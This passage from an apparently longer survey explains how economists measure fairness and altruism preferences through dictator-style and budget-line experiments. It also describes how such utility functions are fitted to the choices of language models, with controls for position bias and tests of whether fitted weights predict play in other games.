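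The Berlin games lie between the two roles, because the chooser is a party but usually has nothing to gain or lose. When the chooser's own payoff is fixed, an experimenter cannot estimate b or λ, as with an outsider, but α and β still affect the choice because the chooser can be ahead of or behind the others. An experimenter could therefore give a language model the envy game twice, once as the person with 8 marks and once as an outside judge of the same three people. A maximin-efficiency chooser picks A both times. A model that picked A as the judge and C as the person with 8 marks would show an aversion to being behind.

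## Changing the price of giving, and four choices that separate the models

The Berlin games mostly fix the chooser's own payoff, so they show little about how much money a chooser would give up for someone else. To measure that, an experimenter has to vary the price of giving, the amount the chooser loses for each unit the partner gains. In a plain dictator game, the price is always 1. Choosers with different utility functions can all split the money evenly at that price but choose differently when it rises or falls.

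### Budgets with different prices

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous partner. The tokens could be worth more to one of them than to the other. For example, a student might have 60 tokens worth 1 point each if kept and 2 points each if passed on, which makes the price of giving 1/2. Each point was worth 10 cents. Most students faced eight budgets, with prices from 1/3 to 3. The last group of 34 faced eleven, with prices from 1/4 to 4.

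Budgets like these can separate the two CES parameters, b and r, which a plain dictator game cannot. If p is the price of giving, the best division for a CES chooser satisfies

x/y = (p·b/(1 − b))^(1/(1 − r)).

At a price of 1, CES utility can fit a dictator who keeps $74 of $100 with r at 1/2, close to zero or at −1, as long as b is adjusted to match. If each dollar given becomes two dollars for the recipient, the dictator keeps $59, $74 or $80, respectively. The lower price also distinguishes between values of r for a dictator who splits evenly at a price of 1. This dictator keeps almost nothing if r is just under 1, $33 if r is 1/2, and $67 if only the smaller payoff matters, which gives both players $67.

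For the functions with two partner weights, each price p sets a threshold of p/(1 + p). A chooser who is ahead gives if w_ahead is above the threshold, and continues past equality only if w_behind is also above it. A Fehr–Schmidt dictator with β = 0.4 therefore equalises the payoffs at a price of 1/2, where the threshold is 1/3, and keeps everything at a price of 1, where the threshold is 1/2. Testing several prices narrows β down to an interval but can't measure α, because no Fehr–Schmidt dictator gives past equal payoffs, however strongly it would dislike being behind.

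About 23% of the students kept everything on every budget, and 14% always equalised the payoffs. Another 6% allocated the tokens to whoever could get more points for them, which maximises the total. Andreoni and Miller assigned the other students to the nearest of these three patterns, which raised the shares to 47%, 30% and 22%.

Averaging over all the students would hide these differences. With 60 tokens and a price of 1/2, a student has to pass 20 tokens to equalise the payoffs, and the average student passed 19.4. On that budget alone, the group looks like one person who wants equal payoffs. But with 40 tokens and a price of 3, equality requires passing 30 tokens, and the average student passed 8.

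To test whether students disliked being behind, Andreoni and Miller gave the last group five more decisions. In one, the student had 10 tokens, the partner had 130, and the student chose the value of every token, from 0 to 10 cents. Lowering the value makes both people poorer and shrinks the gap between them. A Fehr–Schmidt chooser with α above 1/12 should choose zero, because 10 − 120α is then negative, and one with a smaller α should choose 10 cents. All the other candidates predict 10 cents, including ERC, because the shares are the same at every value.

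Eight of the 34 students (23%) chose less than 10 cents at least once, mostly when they were behind. Only one ever chose zero. The other seven gave up part of the money, which the linear Fehr–Schmidt function allows only as a mistake or a tie. These decisions show that some people dislike being behind, but that a linear penalty describes that dislike badly.

### Fifty budgets per person

Andreoni and Miller had only eight or eleven choices per student, so they had to pool similar students to estimate b and r. In *Individual Preferences for Giving*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005) collected enough choices to estimate both parameters for each person. Their 76 Berkeley undergraduates each saw 50 randomly drawn budget lines on a screen and clicked on the division they wanted. In the published article (2007), they added budgets for three people, which show how a chooser trades off the payoffs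 of two others.

Before fitting any utility functions, Fisman and colleagues checked whether the choices were consistent. Suppose someone picks division A when B is cheaper, and on another budget picks B when A is cheaper. No utility function that rises with both payoffs can produce both choices. The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP), which Andreoni and Miller named their paper after, rules out such contradictions, including longer chains of them. The *critical cost efficiency index* is a common measure of how badly someone violates GARP. A score of 1 means there are no contradictions that matter, and a score of 0.95 means that shrinking every budget by 5% would remove them.

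Of the 76 students, 54 scored above 0.90. Simulated random choosers averaged 0.60 over 50 budgets but 0.91 over eight. So a score of 0.91 on eight budgets is no evidence of consistency, and a language model's score means little without the random benchmark for the same budgets.

Twenty students were perfectly selfish. Fisman and colleagues fitted CES utility to 45 students, after excluding those who were nearly always selfish or too inconsistent. The estimate of r was positive for 24 of the 45, who spent more of their budget on the partner when giving was cheap. It was negative for 16, who spent less then because the partner needed fewer tokens to keep up, and about zero for the other five. Fisman and colleagues conclude that most people care more about raising the total than about reducing differences. The counts lean that way, though 24 out of 45 is a narrow majority.

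CES utility always rises with the partner's payoff, so fitting it cannot produce a negative w_behind. In these estimates, a student who disliked being behind would appear selfish or appear to have a low r.

### Keeping the chooser ahead or behind

Kerschbamer (2015), in *The Geometry of Distributional Preferences and a Non-Parametric Identification Approach*, measures the two positions separately with two short lists of choices between (10, 10) and an alternative. The alternative gives the partner 13 in the first list and 7 in the second, and the chooser's payoff from it rises from 8 to 12 over each list. Kerschbamer calls this the *equality equivalence test* because it identifies the point at which an unequal allocation is as good as the equal one. The table gives the partner weights at which a chooser takes each alternative over (10, 10).

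| Alternative, partner at 13 | Chosen if w_behind is at least | Alternative, partner at 7 | Chosen if w_ahead is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 13) | 2/5 | (8, 7) | −2 |
| (9, 13) | 1/4 | (9, 7) | −1/2 |
| (10, 13) | 0 | (10, 7) | 0 |
| (11, 13) | −1/2 | (11, 7) | 1/4 |
| (12, 13) | −2 | (12, 7) | 2/5 |

Someone who refuses (10, 13) but accepts (11, 13) has a w_behind between −1/2 and 0, which is an α of up to 1/2. Smaller steps would narrow the interval. The classification doesn't depend on the two-weight formula. It assumes little more than that people prefer more money for themselves, and that their attitude to the partner's money changes only where the payoffs are equal. But the basic test gives only the direction and rough strength of that attitude. Kerschbamer notes that it doesn't distinguish altruism from a taste for efficiency, or Fehr–Schmidt from ERC.

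In the 2009 experiment at Innsbruck, 92 of 96 choosers answered consistently. About two thirds were at least weakly benevolent in both positions, a quarter fitted some form of inequality aversion, and fewer than 7% were spiteful. But almost half would not give up even one euro to move the partner's payoff by three euros in either direction. Their answers to the two middle rows, where helping the partner costs nothing, determined which group these people fell into. The firmest result is that w_ahead was at least as high as w_behind for 95% of the choosers.

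*The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2018) used more choices and a logit rule. Its 174 students in Zurich made 39 choices between two allocations. The student was behind the partner under both options in 13 choices, ahead under both in another 13, and ahead under one and behind under the other in the remaining 13. The price varied within each set, and some prices were negative, so a student had to pay to make the partner poorer. These choices identify w_ahead, w_behind and the noise. Another 78 choices, in which the partner had first done something kind or unkind, identify two parameters for reciprocity. The students repeated all the choices three months later.

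Bruhin and colleagues used the data to sort the students into a few types, each with its own weights, rather than fitting one function to everybody or a separate one to each student. They found that three types gave the clearest and most stable sorting.

| Type | Share of students | Pays to give the partner $1 when ahead | Pays to give the partner $1 when behind | w_ahead | w_behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
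| Strongly altruistic | about 40% | 86 cents | 19 cents | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Moderately altruistic | about 50% | 15 cents | 7 cents | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Averse to being behind | about 10% | nothing significant | pays to take money away | about 0 | negative |

The weights in the last two columns follow from the payments, because a chooser who pays up to c dollars to give the partner one dollar has a weight of c/(1 + c). The maximin–efficiency model can represent both altruistic types, with λ of about 0.55 and δ of about 0.65 for the strong altruists, and λ of about 0.14 and δ of about 0.5 for the moderate ones. No type fit Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that choosers dislike inequality both when ahead and when behind, and no type was purely selfish.

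The third type's exact weight is uncertain. Bruhin and colleagues report that these students would spend 78 cents to take a dollar from a richer partner. Their formula implies a w_behind of about −3.5, but the design can measure only weights between −3 and 1. They may have dropped the minus sign from a weight of −0.44 before converting it, which would give 78 cents instead of the correct amount of about 30 cents.

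All of these experiments used students. Bruhin and colleagues cite a study by Kerschbamer and Muller of 3,500 people in a German internet panel, in which roughly two thirds disliked inequality whether it favoured them or others. So the altruistic majorities in Innsbruck and Zurich, like the economics students in Berlin, aren't a safe benchmark for human behaviour.

### Language models on budget lines

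In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong brought the budget method to language models. They gave an early GPT model budgets to divide in four areas (risk, time, food and giving) and used the critical cost efficiency index and three other measures to score how consistent its choices were. They also plotted how it divided each budget against the relative price, the relationship that identifies r. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts use several of the human instruments above on newer models. They count the 2023 paper among studies that found substantial consistency along with effects of context.

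*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and giving tasks with four later models. In the giving task, the model divided 100 points between itself and another agent, with different exchange rates for the two. Each language model simulated 100 participants, who each made 25 such choices.

| Language model | Average consistency score in the giving task |
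|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.999 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.968 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.994 |
| Human samples in comparable tasks | 0.860 to 0.967 |

Random choices scored significantly lower than all four, so the budgets were varied enough to detect inconsistency. Personas did not significantly change the scores. The scores of the two small models, Llama and Qwen, fell when they had to make all 25 choices in one reply or pick from a list of 21 divisions.

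High scores like these rule out arbitrary answers, but they don't show that a model weighs anyone's payoff. A program that always gives away half the points, whatever the exchange rates, scores a perfect 1, because a CES chooser with b = 1/2 and r close to zero would do the same. A program that always gives away 30 points, or always gives away none, also scores 1. The tendency to give half that Dodivers and Rafai found in ChatGPT-3.5 would therefore pass the consistency test, and a CES fit would return precise parameters for it.

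The procedure may also have raised the scores. Wang and colleagues asked for the choices one at a time in the same conversation, so a model could see its earlier answers and repeat its rule. Asking for each choice in a separate conversation would show whether the model arrives at the same rule each time.

### Four choices and the answers they predict

A researcher who wants to know which utility function fits, and doesn't yet need precise parameters, can start with far fewer choices. Each of the main candidates predicts a different pattern of answers to the four choices below. In the first three, the chooser's payoff is listed first. In the fourth, the chooser gets 50 either way and decides how to divide 100 between two other people.

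| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (50, 50) | (50, 90) |
| 2 | (100, 20) | (80, 50) |
| 3 | (50, 90) | (30, 120) |
| 4 | others get 20 and 80 | others get 50 and 50 |

The next table shows the utility of the first option, then the second, under linear altruism (b = 0.5), Fehr–Schmidt (α = 0.5, β = 0.6) and the maximin–efficiency model (λ = 0.8, δ = 0.5). In the fourth choice, linear altruism uses the average payoff of the other two people, and Fehr–Schmidt uses the three-person formula.

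| Choice | Linear altruism | Fehr–Schmidt | Maximin–efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, 70: second | 50, 30: first | 70, 86: second |
| 2 | 60, 65: second | 52, 62: second | 76, 88: second |
| 3 | 70, 75: second | 30, −15: first | 86, 78: first |
| 4 | 50, 50: indifferent | 33.5, 50: second | 78, 90: second |

Fehr and Schmidt's original model requires α to be at least as large as β. The example value of α is slightly below β, but raising it to 0.6 or more meets the requirement and changes none of the answers.

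ERC has no fixed formula, but we can predict all four choices by assuming that the chooser strongly prefers an equal share. In the first choice, both options give the chooser the same money, but its share is half the total under (50, 50) and 36% under (50, 90), so it takes the first option. In the second, a strong enough preference for equality leads it to give up 20 units of money to lower its share from 83% to 62%, much closer to half. In the third, moving to (30, 120) would lose it money and take its share further from half, from 36% to 20%, so it takes the first option. In the fourth, it gets 50 out of 150 under both options, so it is indifferent.

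Linear altruism predicts the second option in choices 1, 2 and 3 and indifference in choice 4. Fehr–Schmidt predicts the first option in choices 1 and 3 and the second in choices 2 and 4. ERC makes the same predictions as Fehr–Schmidt except in choice 4, where it predicts indifference. Maximin–efficiency predicts the first option in choice 3 and the second in the other three.

Choices 2 and 3 test linear altruism at every value of b, as Charness and Rabin's pair of choices at a cost of 100 did. In both, the chooser gives up 20 and the partner gains 30, so the price of giving is 2/3. A linear altruist accepts both if b is below 0.6 and refuses both if it is above. Different people answered the two choices in Charness and Rabin's pair, but a language model can answer both.

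The test also works when choices are noisy. Under linear altruism, the second option is better by 30 − 50b in both choices, so the logit rule predicts the same acceptance rate in both, whatever the values of b and the noise parameter. If a model accepts in 80% of runs when ahead and 40% when behind, a single altruism weight can't explain the difference. With 100 runs of each choice, the standard error of the difference is at most about 7 points, so a gap of 40 points is easy to detect.

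### Parameter values that blur the pattern

The same functions predict different choices when their parameters change. In the two-weight scheme, a chooser takes the second option in choice 1 if w_behind is above zero, in choice 2 if w_ahead is above 0.4, and in choice 3 if w_behind is above 0.4. These conditions show where two candidates become hard to tell apart.

| Utility function | Parameters that change the pattern | Answers to choices 1 to 3 | Same first three answers as |
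|---|---|---|---|
| Linear altruism | b between 0.6 and 1 | second, first, first | maximin–efficiency with low λ |
| Fehr–Schmidt | β below 0.4 | first, first, first | ERC with a weak taste for equality |
| Maximin–efficiency | δ = 0.5, λ below 0.5 | second, first, first | linear altruism with high b |
| Maximin–efficiency | λ = 0.8, δ below 1/6 | second, second, second | linear altruism with low b |
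| ERC | k below about 205 in the example formula | first, first, first | Fehr–Schmidt with low β |

Some of these values are common. The b of 0.6 that Mei and colleagues estimated for people makes a linear altruist indifferent in choices 2 and 3. Charness and Rabin's average w_ahead of 0.42 is barely above the threshold in choice 2, so a person with that weight would be nearly indifferent there. A purely selfish chooser takes the first option in choices 2 and 3 and has no preference in the other two.

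A Fehr–Schmidt chooser with α = 0 and a maximin–efficiency chooser with δ = 1 both put no weight on a richer partner's payoff, so neither has a preference in choice 1. For two people, their utility functions are identical if β equals λ. Adding a taste for efficiency to Fehr–Schmidt causes a similar overlap. Choice 1 therefore tests the sign of w_behind, not which model applies. Separating the extended models requires three-person games such as Engelmann and Strobel's envy game.

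CES utility can also make the same choices as the maximin–efficiency model. With b = 1/2 and r = 1/2, it takes the second option in choices 1 and 2 and narrowly prefers the first in choice 3 (utilities of 68.5 and 67.5). In choice 4 it prefers the even division, if the formula treats the two others symmetrically. An experimenter needs budget lines to distinguish the two models, because CES utility with r below 1 predicts that giving changes gradually with its price, whereas the maximin–efficiency model predicts jumps between keeping everything, equalising and giving everything away.

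Choice 4 is meant to separate the pairs in the table, but in each pair it leaves one chooser with a clear preference and the other indifferent. Indifference is awkward to test because an indifferent model might choose at random, always take the first option, or settle on the even division because it looks tidy. Paying the chooser 51 instead of 50 under the uneven option solves this problem. Linear altruists and ERC choosers should now take the uneven option for the extra unit, unless the example ERC chooser's k is above about 51,000. The Fehr–Schmidt chooser still prefers the even option, by 50 to 34.5, and so does the maximin–efficiency chooser, by 90 to 78.6.

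### Controls for a language model

In the four choices as printed above, linear altruism predicts the second option whenever it makes a prediction, so a language model that always picks the second option would look like a perfect linear altruist. GPT-4o preferred the option labelled "Right" in Manning and Horton's experiment, so this kind of bias does occur. Every pair has to appear in both orders, with the labels swapped independently of the order, so that "A" is sometimes the first option and sometimes the second. The researcher can also estimate a term for position in the logit rule. If that term is larger than typical differences in utility, the fitted weights reflect only a small part of the language model's behaviour.

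It also helps to vary which person's payoff comes first within each option. A model that mixes up the two people would choose (50, 90) over (30, 120) as if it received the 90 or 120 itself, and its answers would fit none of the formulas. Wang and colleagues included understanding questions before their budget tasks. It is safer to ask such questions in separate conversations, since calculating both payoffs just before choosing may draw the model's attention to the partner or to the gap between the payoffs.

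Round numbers are another problem, because 50 is a focal point and (50, 50) looks like the answer to a question about fairness. Choice 2 could instead be between (103, 19) and (82, 51), and choice 3 between (47, 91) and (26, 123). The chooser gives up 21 and the partner gains 32 in both, so linear altruism still predicts the same answer to each, and the three example choosers answer as before. If a model's answers change with these numbers, it was probably reacting to the round numbers in the original choices.

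Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number tests every candidate except ERC at once, since only an ERC chooser's preferred option can depend on the scale. Under the example ERC formula with k = 400, multiplying the payoffs by ten changes the answer to choice 2, because moving closer to an equal share is worth about 39 units of money to this chooser, which is more than the original cost of 20 but less than the new cost of 200. If the noise parameter stays fixed in dollars, larger payoffs make choices more consistent under every formula, so researchers should look for reversed answers rather than more consistent ones.

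A choice at a single price shows only whether the partner weight is above or below one threshold. If the partner always gains 30 and the cost to the chooser is 5, 10, 20 or 30, the thresholds are 1/7, 1/4, 2/5 and 1/2. A model that stops giving partway through this series has a weight between the thresholds for the highest cost it accepts and the lowest cost it refuses. The researcher should run the series once with the chooser ahead throughout and once with the chooser behind throughout.

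Choices at ordinary prices don't measure α, so the set also needs choices in which the chooser can give up some of their own payoff to make a richer partner poorer. Between (50, 90) and (45, 60), only a chooser with w_behind below −1/5 takes the second option. A Fehr–Schmidt chooser with α = 0.5 takes it, because the first option scores 30 and the second 37.5. Refusing a free gift to the partner in choice 1 is weaker evidence, because the model gives up nothing and might refuse only because (50, 50) looks fair. Giving up 5 units to reduce the partner's payoff is harder to explain as a reflex.

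Each choice should start a new conversation. Otherwise the model can copy its earlier answers, and 20 choices may contain little more information than the first. The story around the payoffs should also vary, because studies cited by Abels and colleagues have found that order and context both shift the answers of language models.

### Comparing the formulas on new choices

Once a model has answered a varied set of choices, the researcher can fit all the candidate formulas with the same logit rule and compare them. The usual score is the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a formula assigned to the options the model chose. Assigning the chosen option a probability of 80% adds −0.22 to the score, 50% adds −0.69, and 1% adds −4.61. Because a confident mistake lowers the score so much, a formula that predicts most choices correctly can still score lower than a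 more cautious one.

An extra parameter can never worsen the best score on the choices used for fitting, so a comparison has to charge for it. One common way is the *Bayesian information criterion*, which is

(number of parameters)·ln(number of choices) − 2·(log-likelihood),

and lower is better. Charness and Rabin's human data show how it works. With 903 choices, each parameter costs about 6.8 points. Counting the noise parameter, the fit with a single partner weight scores 1,162.6 and the fit with two weights scores 1,075.8, so the second weight easily pays for itself. The fit that sets w_behind to zero and estimates only w_ahead scores 1,069.4, which is better still.

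This formula assumes that choices are independent, but repeated runs of a language model are not. A thousand answers to one prompt provide a lot of information about that prompt but almost none about others. Counting them as a thousand independent choices makes the effects of minor quirks in wording look like decisive evidence for whichever utility function happens to match them.

A better check is to fit the formulas on some choices and score them on others, holding out whole prices, payoff scales and stories. This is a harder test than holding out a random fifth of the runs, where every test prompt has already appeared in the fit and a formula can do well by matching those prompts one by one. For example, the researcher could estimate the weights from choices at prices of 1/6, 1/3 and 1 in one story and predict the answers at 2/3 in another. CES and the two-weight functions may fit the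 first set equally well but predict different answers in the second.

Bruhin and colleagues used preferences estimated from 160 students' two-option choices to predict what the same students would do in other games. Separate estimates for each student required 640 parameters. Estimates for three types of student required only 12 and predicted behavior almost as well. For language models, one could similarly compare a single set of weights for all prompts, a few sets for groups of prompts, and a separate set for each prompt. If only the separate sets predict well, the weights describe the prompts more than the model.

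The comparison should also include simple rules that don't involve preferences, such as always picking the second option, always picking the most equal one, or giving half. If a utility function can't predict new choices better than these rules, we shouldn't interpret it as describing a language model's preferences.

Held-out choices and penalties for extra parameters cannot separate formulas that rank every allocation the same way. In two-person games, Fehr–Schmidt with an added taste for efficiency always gets a larger penalty than the plain two-weight scheme because it has one more parameter. That difference reflects how the researcher wrote the formula and is not evidence about motives. It is therefore clearer to estimate w_ahead and w_behind without restricting their signs, and then check which of the named models allow the result.

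## Do fitted preferences predict choices in other games?

A fitted utility function can be tested on held-out choices of the same kind. A harder test is to use the weights estimated in one game to predict the same chooser's decisions in a different game, where planning, trust or revenge may matter as well as the payoffs. Economists ran this harder test on people years before anyone ran it on language models, and the results for people were discouraging.

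### The human benchmark

Blanco and colleagues had 72 students, none of them economists, play four games once each without learning the results until the end. The researchers estimated each student's α from their responses in the ultimatum game and β from their choices in the modified dictator game. They excluded 11 students who had no single switching point. Among the remaining 61, α and β were unrelated (a correlation of −0.03), although Fehr and Schmidt had assumed a positive correlation.

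The test used the other two games and the students' own ultimatum offers. In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second player chooses after seeing the first player's choice. Both get £14 if both cooperate and £10 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets £17 and the other gets £7. A second player who cooperates after the first has cooperated therefore gives up £3, and the partner gains £7. In a two-person public goods game, each player has £10, and every pound contributed pays each of them 70 pence, so the contributor gives up 30 pence and the partner gains 70. The price of giving, p, is 3/7 in both games, which makes the threshold p/(1 + p) equal to 0.3. A Fehr–Schmidt player with β below 0.3 should defect in the first game and contribute nothing in the second.

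| Decision | Predicted for | Students who should | Students who did | Of those who should | Of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers half in the ultimatum game | β above 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Contributes nothing to the public good | β below 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Cooperates as first player | α below 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |
| Defects after the first player cooperated | β below 0.3 | 20 | 38 | 16 of 20 | 22 of 41 |

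The ultimatum row leaves out two students who offered more than half. The threshold for first players assumes that they know how many second players have a β above 0.3.

In the first three rows, the predicted totals are close to the actual ones, and none of the three differences is statistically significant. But the students who made a given choice were often not the ones whose parameters predicted it. For example, first players cooperated about a third of the time whether their α was low or high. In the last row, 41 students should have cooperated and only 23 did, but students with a low β were more likely to defect than the others (80% against 54%).

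Mistaken beliefs about the partner cannot explain all the failed predictions, because some predictions don't depend on what the partner does. A player with β above 0.5 should always offer half, and one with β below 0.3 should always contribute nothing. Careless one-off answers also seem an unlikely explanation, since decisions were correlated across roles and games. Students who cooperated as second players also made higher ultimatum offers (a correlation of 0.49), contributed more (0.41) and cooperated more often as first players (0.43). Blanco and colleagues suggest that different motives dominate in different games, that the Fehr–Schmidt function can reproduce the effects of each, and that the motives are only weakly related within a person. They add that ERC has the same implications in these games, and that their results also count against the Charness–Rabin model without reciprocity.

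A pooled fit hides this. When Blanco and colleagues estimated one α, one β and one noise parameter for all students and games together, they got α = 0.91 and β = 0.38, close to the averages that Fehr and Schmidt had assumed. The model also fit significantly better than pure selfishness. From those results alone, it would have looked successful. Mei and colleagues' overall b for ChatGPT is also a pooled estimate, and their separate estimates for each game varied.

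### Adding planning and mistakes to the utility function

Abels and colleagues ran a similar test in October 2026 on three open-weight models: Google's Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model took 15 choice tests, including several of the human tests described in the previous section, and played three games of one to five rounds against a scripted partner.

Both players get 10 tokens in every round of each game. In the public goods game, a contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor and also pays the partner. In the collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose part of what they kept if their combined contributions miss a target. In the common-pool resource dilemma, they decide how much to take from a shared stock that can collapse. The players' choices also change an environmental score, E, which never adds to anyone's tokens.

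The utility function has four weights. In the notation used so far, and leaving out a constant that only sets the scale, it is

U = m·[(1 − a)·x + a·y] − q·|x − y| + v·E, with m + |q| + v = 1.

Here m is the weight on money, a is the share of it that goes to the partner's money, q is the dislike of a gap in either direction, and v is the weight on the environment. With E held fixed, this is the two-weight scheme again:

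w_ahead = a + q/m and w_behind = a − q/m.

Linear altruism corresponds to q = 0, and the formula also covers the maximin–efficiency model. It mostly does not cover the original Fehr–Schmidt model, because the average of that model's two partner weights, (β − α)/2, is negative when α is larger than β, and Abels and colleagues do not let a fall below zero. A chooser with α = 0.5 and β = 0.3 would have to be represented by a value of a near zero and a positive q.

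Predicting choices in a game of several rounds also requires a theory of how the player plans. In a public goods game where each contributed token costs the contributor 0.4 tokens and pays the partner 0.8, one of the scripted partners contributes 10 tokens each round, but contributes nothing in the round after the other player contributes fewer than 5. Contributing 5 costs the player 2 tokens now and preserves a gain of 8 in the next round. A purely selfish planner therefore contributes 5 in every round except the last, and a researcher who fitted preferences without accounting for future rounds would mistake this for altruism.

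Abels and colleagues estimate five behavioural parameters together with the weights. One is the usual precision of choice, the inverse of the noise parameter t. The others are a discount on future rounds, the probability of looking only one round ahead, a tendency to repeat the previous action, and a lapse rate (the chance of picking one of the 11 actions at random). They tell the model the partner's rule and use the same rule in the estimation. For each model, game and persona, they collect about 1,400 episodes from 500 scenarios.

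### Generous on the tests, selfish in the dilemmas

The central comparison uses no persona. On the battery, all three models put about equal weight on their own money and the partner's, but in every game the partner's share of that weight was close to zero. The weight on the payoff gap was close to zero in both settings. The environmental weight was high on the battery and much lower in the games.

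On the battery, these models resemble linear altruists with b near 1/2, the value Mei and colleagues reported for ChatGPT. Here the estimate comes from choices with many different prices of giving, so it isn't an artefact of constant-sum games. The estimate still allows w_ahead and w_behind to differ somewhat, because their difference depends on q/m. If concern for the environment lowers m to 0.3, a q of only 0.03 makes the two partner weights differ by 0.2.

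To see whether the gap between tests and games matters for behaviour, Abels and colleagues used the weights from the battery to predict choices in the final round of each game, when there are no later rounds to plan for. In all three games, all three models earned more for themselves than the weights predicted. The difference was largest for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where the models kept most of their tokens even though the weights implied a much more even split.

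In the other two games, a selfish player can appear to care about the partner. Suppose the joint contribution is d tokens short of the target, and missing the target destroys a fraction f of the kept tokens with probability r. Filling the gap raises the player's own expected payoff when d is below 10·r·f. With a 90% chance of losing everything, even a selfish player would cover a shortfall of 8 tokens. This also benefits the partner, so high partner payoffs in this game are compatible with an estimated altruism near zero.

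### From one dilemma to another

For the second half of the study, Abels and colleagues wrote 24 personas that describe what the model should care about, such as only its own money, other people's money and equality, or only the environment. One persona cares about nothing, and the other 23 translate into target values for the weights. Across those 23, the estimated weights correlated closely with the targets, at 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the resource dilemma and 0.83 on the battery. Personas that valued only their own money had an average altruism share of 0.05 in the games and 0.01 on the battery, while those that valued only the partner's money averaged 0.93 and 0.96.

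The estimates reflected the exact balance of priorities less accurately. Personas with money weights of 1/3 and 1/2 had almost the same average estimated weight in the games (0.47 and 0.48). For a persona that cared only about the environment, the average estimated environmental weight was 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but 0.42 in the resource dilemma.

Abels and colleagues then fitted the model to three quarters of the scenarios at a time and tested its predictions on the rest. In every game, the full model beat a version with the weights fixed at their targets on all six measures, including the share of choices predicted correctly and the log-likelihood. This held even when they re-estimated the behavioural parameters for that version. A version with estimated weights but perfect planning and almost no noise also did worse than the full model.

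Both the weights and the behavioural parameters help predict choices in new scenarios. But the full model was compared only with restricted versions of itself, and none of them used a CES or ERC utility function. The results support including mistakes as well as preferences in the model, but they don't favour one theory of fairness over another.

The researchers tested transfer by applying all the parameters fitted in one game, unchanged, to another and comparing the predictions with those of a perfect planner that followed the persona's target weights. The transferred model usually predicted at least as many choices correctly as the planner. It did better in every transfer to the collective-risk dilemma and slightly worse in a few others, such as from the resource dilemma to the public goods game for Muse. Its log-likelihood was higher in every case, but Abels and colleagues note that the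 size of this advantage mainly reflects the planner's near-certain predictions, which log-likelihood penalizes heavily when they are wrong. Parameters fitted in the collective-risk dilemma best predicted the other two games. Those fitted in the resource dilemma transferred poorly to the public goods game, where they predicted payoffs and environmental outcomes less accurately than the perfect planner did.

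Their main finding is that weights from the standard tests did not consistently predict play in the dilemmas, while models fitted in one dilemma kept some predictive value in the others. The evidence for the two results differs: the standard tests failed in final rounds without a persona, whereas the transfers between games succeeded over all rounds with personas, and against a different rival. A persona that cares only about its own money and one that cares only about the partner's will play differently in any game, so a fit can transfer well across personas even if a language model's default preferences are unstable.

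Across the same personas, a game's estimated weights were generally tracked better by estimates from another game than by the test battery, most clearly for the weights on money and the environment. For Gemma and Qwen, the battery tracked the altruism weight about as well as another game did. The tests therefore reliably picked up an instruction to be altruistic, but they did not reveal how altruistic the models would be in a game without one.

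### Where the difference could come from

The failure persisted in final rounds, so poor planning can't fully explain it. Wrong beliefs about the partner are also an unlikely cause in the public goods game. A linear altruist doesn't need to predict the partner's move, because the cost of contributing a token and the partner's gain from it don't depend on what the partner contributes. In the example with a cost of 0.4 and a gain of 0.8, the price of giving is 1/2. A model with a partner weight of 1/2 should contribute all 10 tokens in the last round, and one with a weight near zero should contribute none.

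Replacing the formula with another function of payoffs would probably not help much either. A final contribution is in effect a dictator's choice among 11 allocations, and any function of the final outcomes must rank those allocations the same whether the prompt calls the task an allocation or a contribution. Part of the shift could come from the range of payoffs, because CES utility can value the partner's money differently at different payoffs and some scenarios begin with one player 30 tokens ahead. But that is unlikely to explain the whole drop in the partner's share from a half to nearly nothing in all three games.

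Reciprocity is a better candidate explanation, because the other person is a passive recipient in the tests, while the partner in the games acts and may have contributed little. Charness and Rabin's parameter for misbehaviour would lower the weight on the partner's payoff when the partner has contributed little. One could test this by comparing final-round choices after generous and stingy partners, or by looking at single-round games, where the partner has no record to reward or punish.

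Another possibility is that the tests measure how a model answers questions that look like tests of fairness. The weight estimated from the battery would then describe the model's choices only on that type of question. Cook and colleagues' disguised dictator games are consistent with this, since offers generally fell when the prompt described a sale or a currency trade. Similarly, the choices of Blanco and colleagues' students in the modified dictator game barely predicted what they contributed to the public good.

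The drop in the environmental weight is harder to interpret than the drop in altruism. Tokens mean the same thing in both settings, but in the tests they go to an environmental organisation or retire pollution permits, while in the games E is an abstract score. The scoring of the tests may also exaggerate the difference. In some tests there is no recipient, and the model divides tokens between itself and an environmental cause. The formula then applies the full money weight m to the model's own tokens, even for a persona that cares only about other people's money. That persona has no reason to keep the tokens, and if it gives them away, the gift raises its fitted environmental weight. This may partly explain why personas meant to value only money had an average money weight of 0.63 in the tests and 0.98 in the games.

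### Reading the scores behind a choice

Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game and one version of each persona, so the fitted weights could also depend on the wording. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested changes in presentation more directly, but for financial risk rather than fairness. They asked twelve models to choose between portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, and to answer with a single letter.

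Buchanan and Foster did not need to sample answers from the seven open-weight models. Before a language model produces a word, it computes a score for every possible next word. At the standard sampling setting, the difference between the scores for "A" and "B" is the logarithm of the odds of choosing A, so it takes the place of (U_A − U_B)/t in the logit rule. A difference of 5 means the model picks A 99.3% of the time, and a difference of 10 means 99.995%. The scores distinguish these two cases, which a hundred sampled answers would hardly do. For the five closed models, Buchanan and Foster mostly relied on repeated answers.

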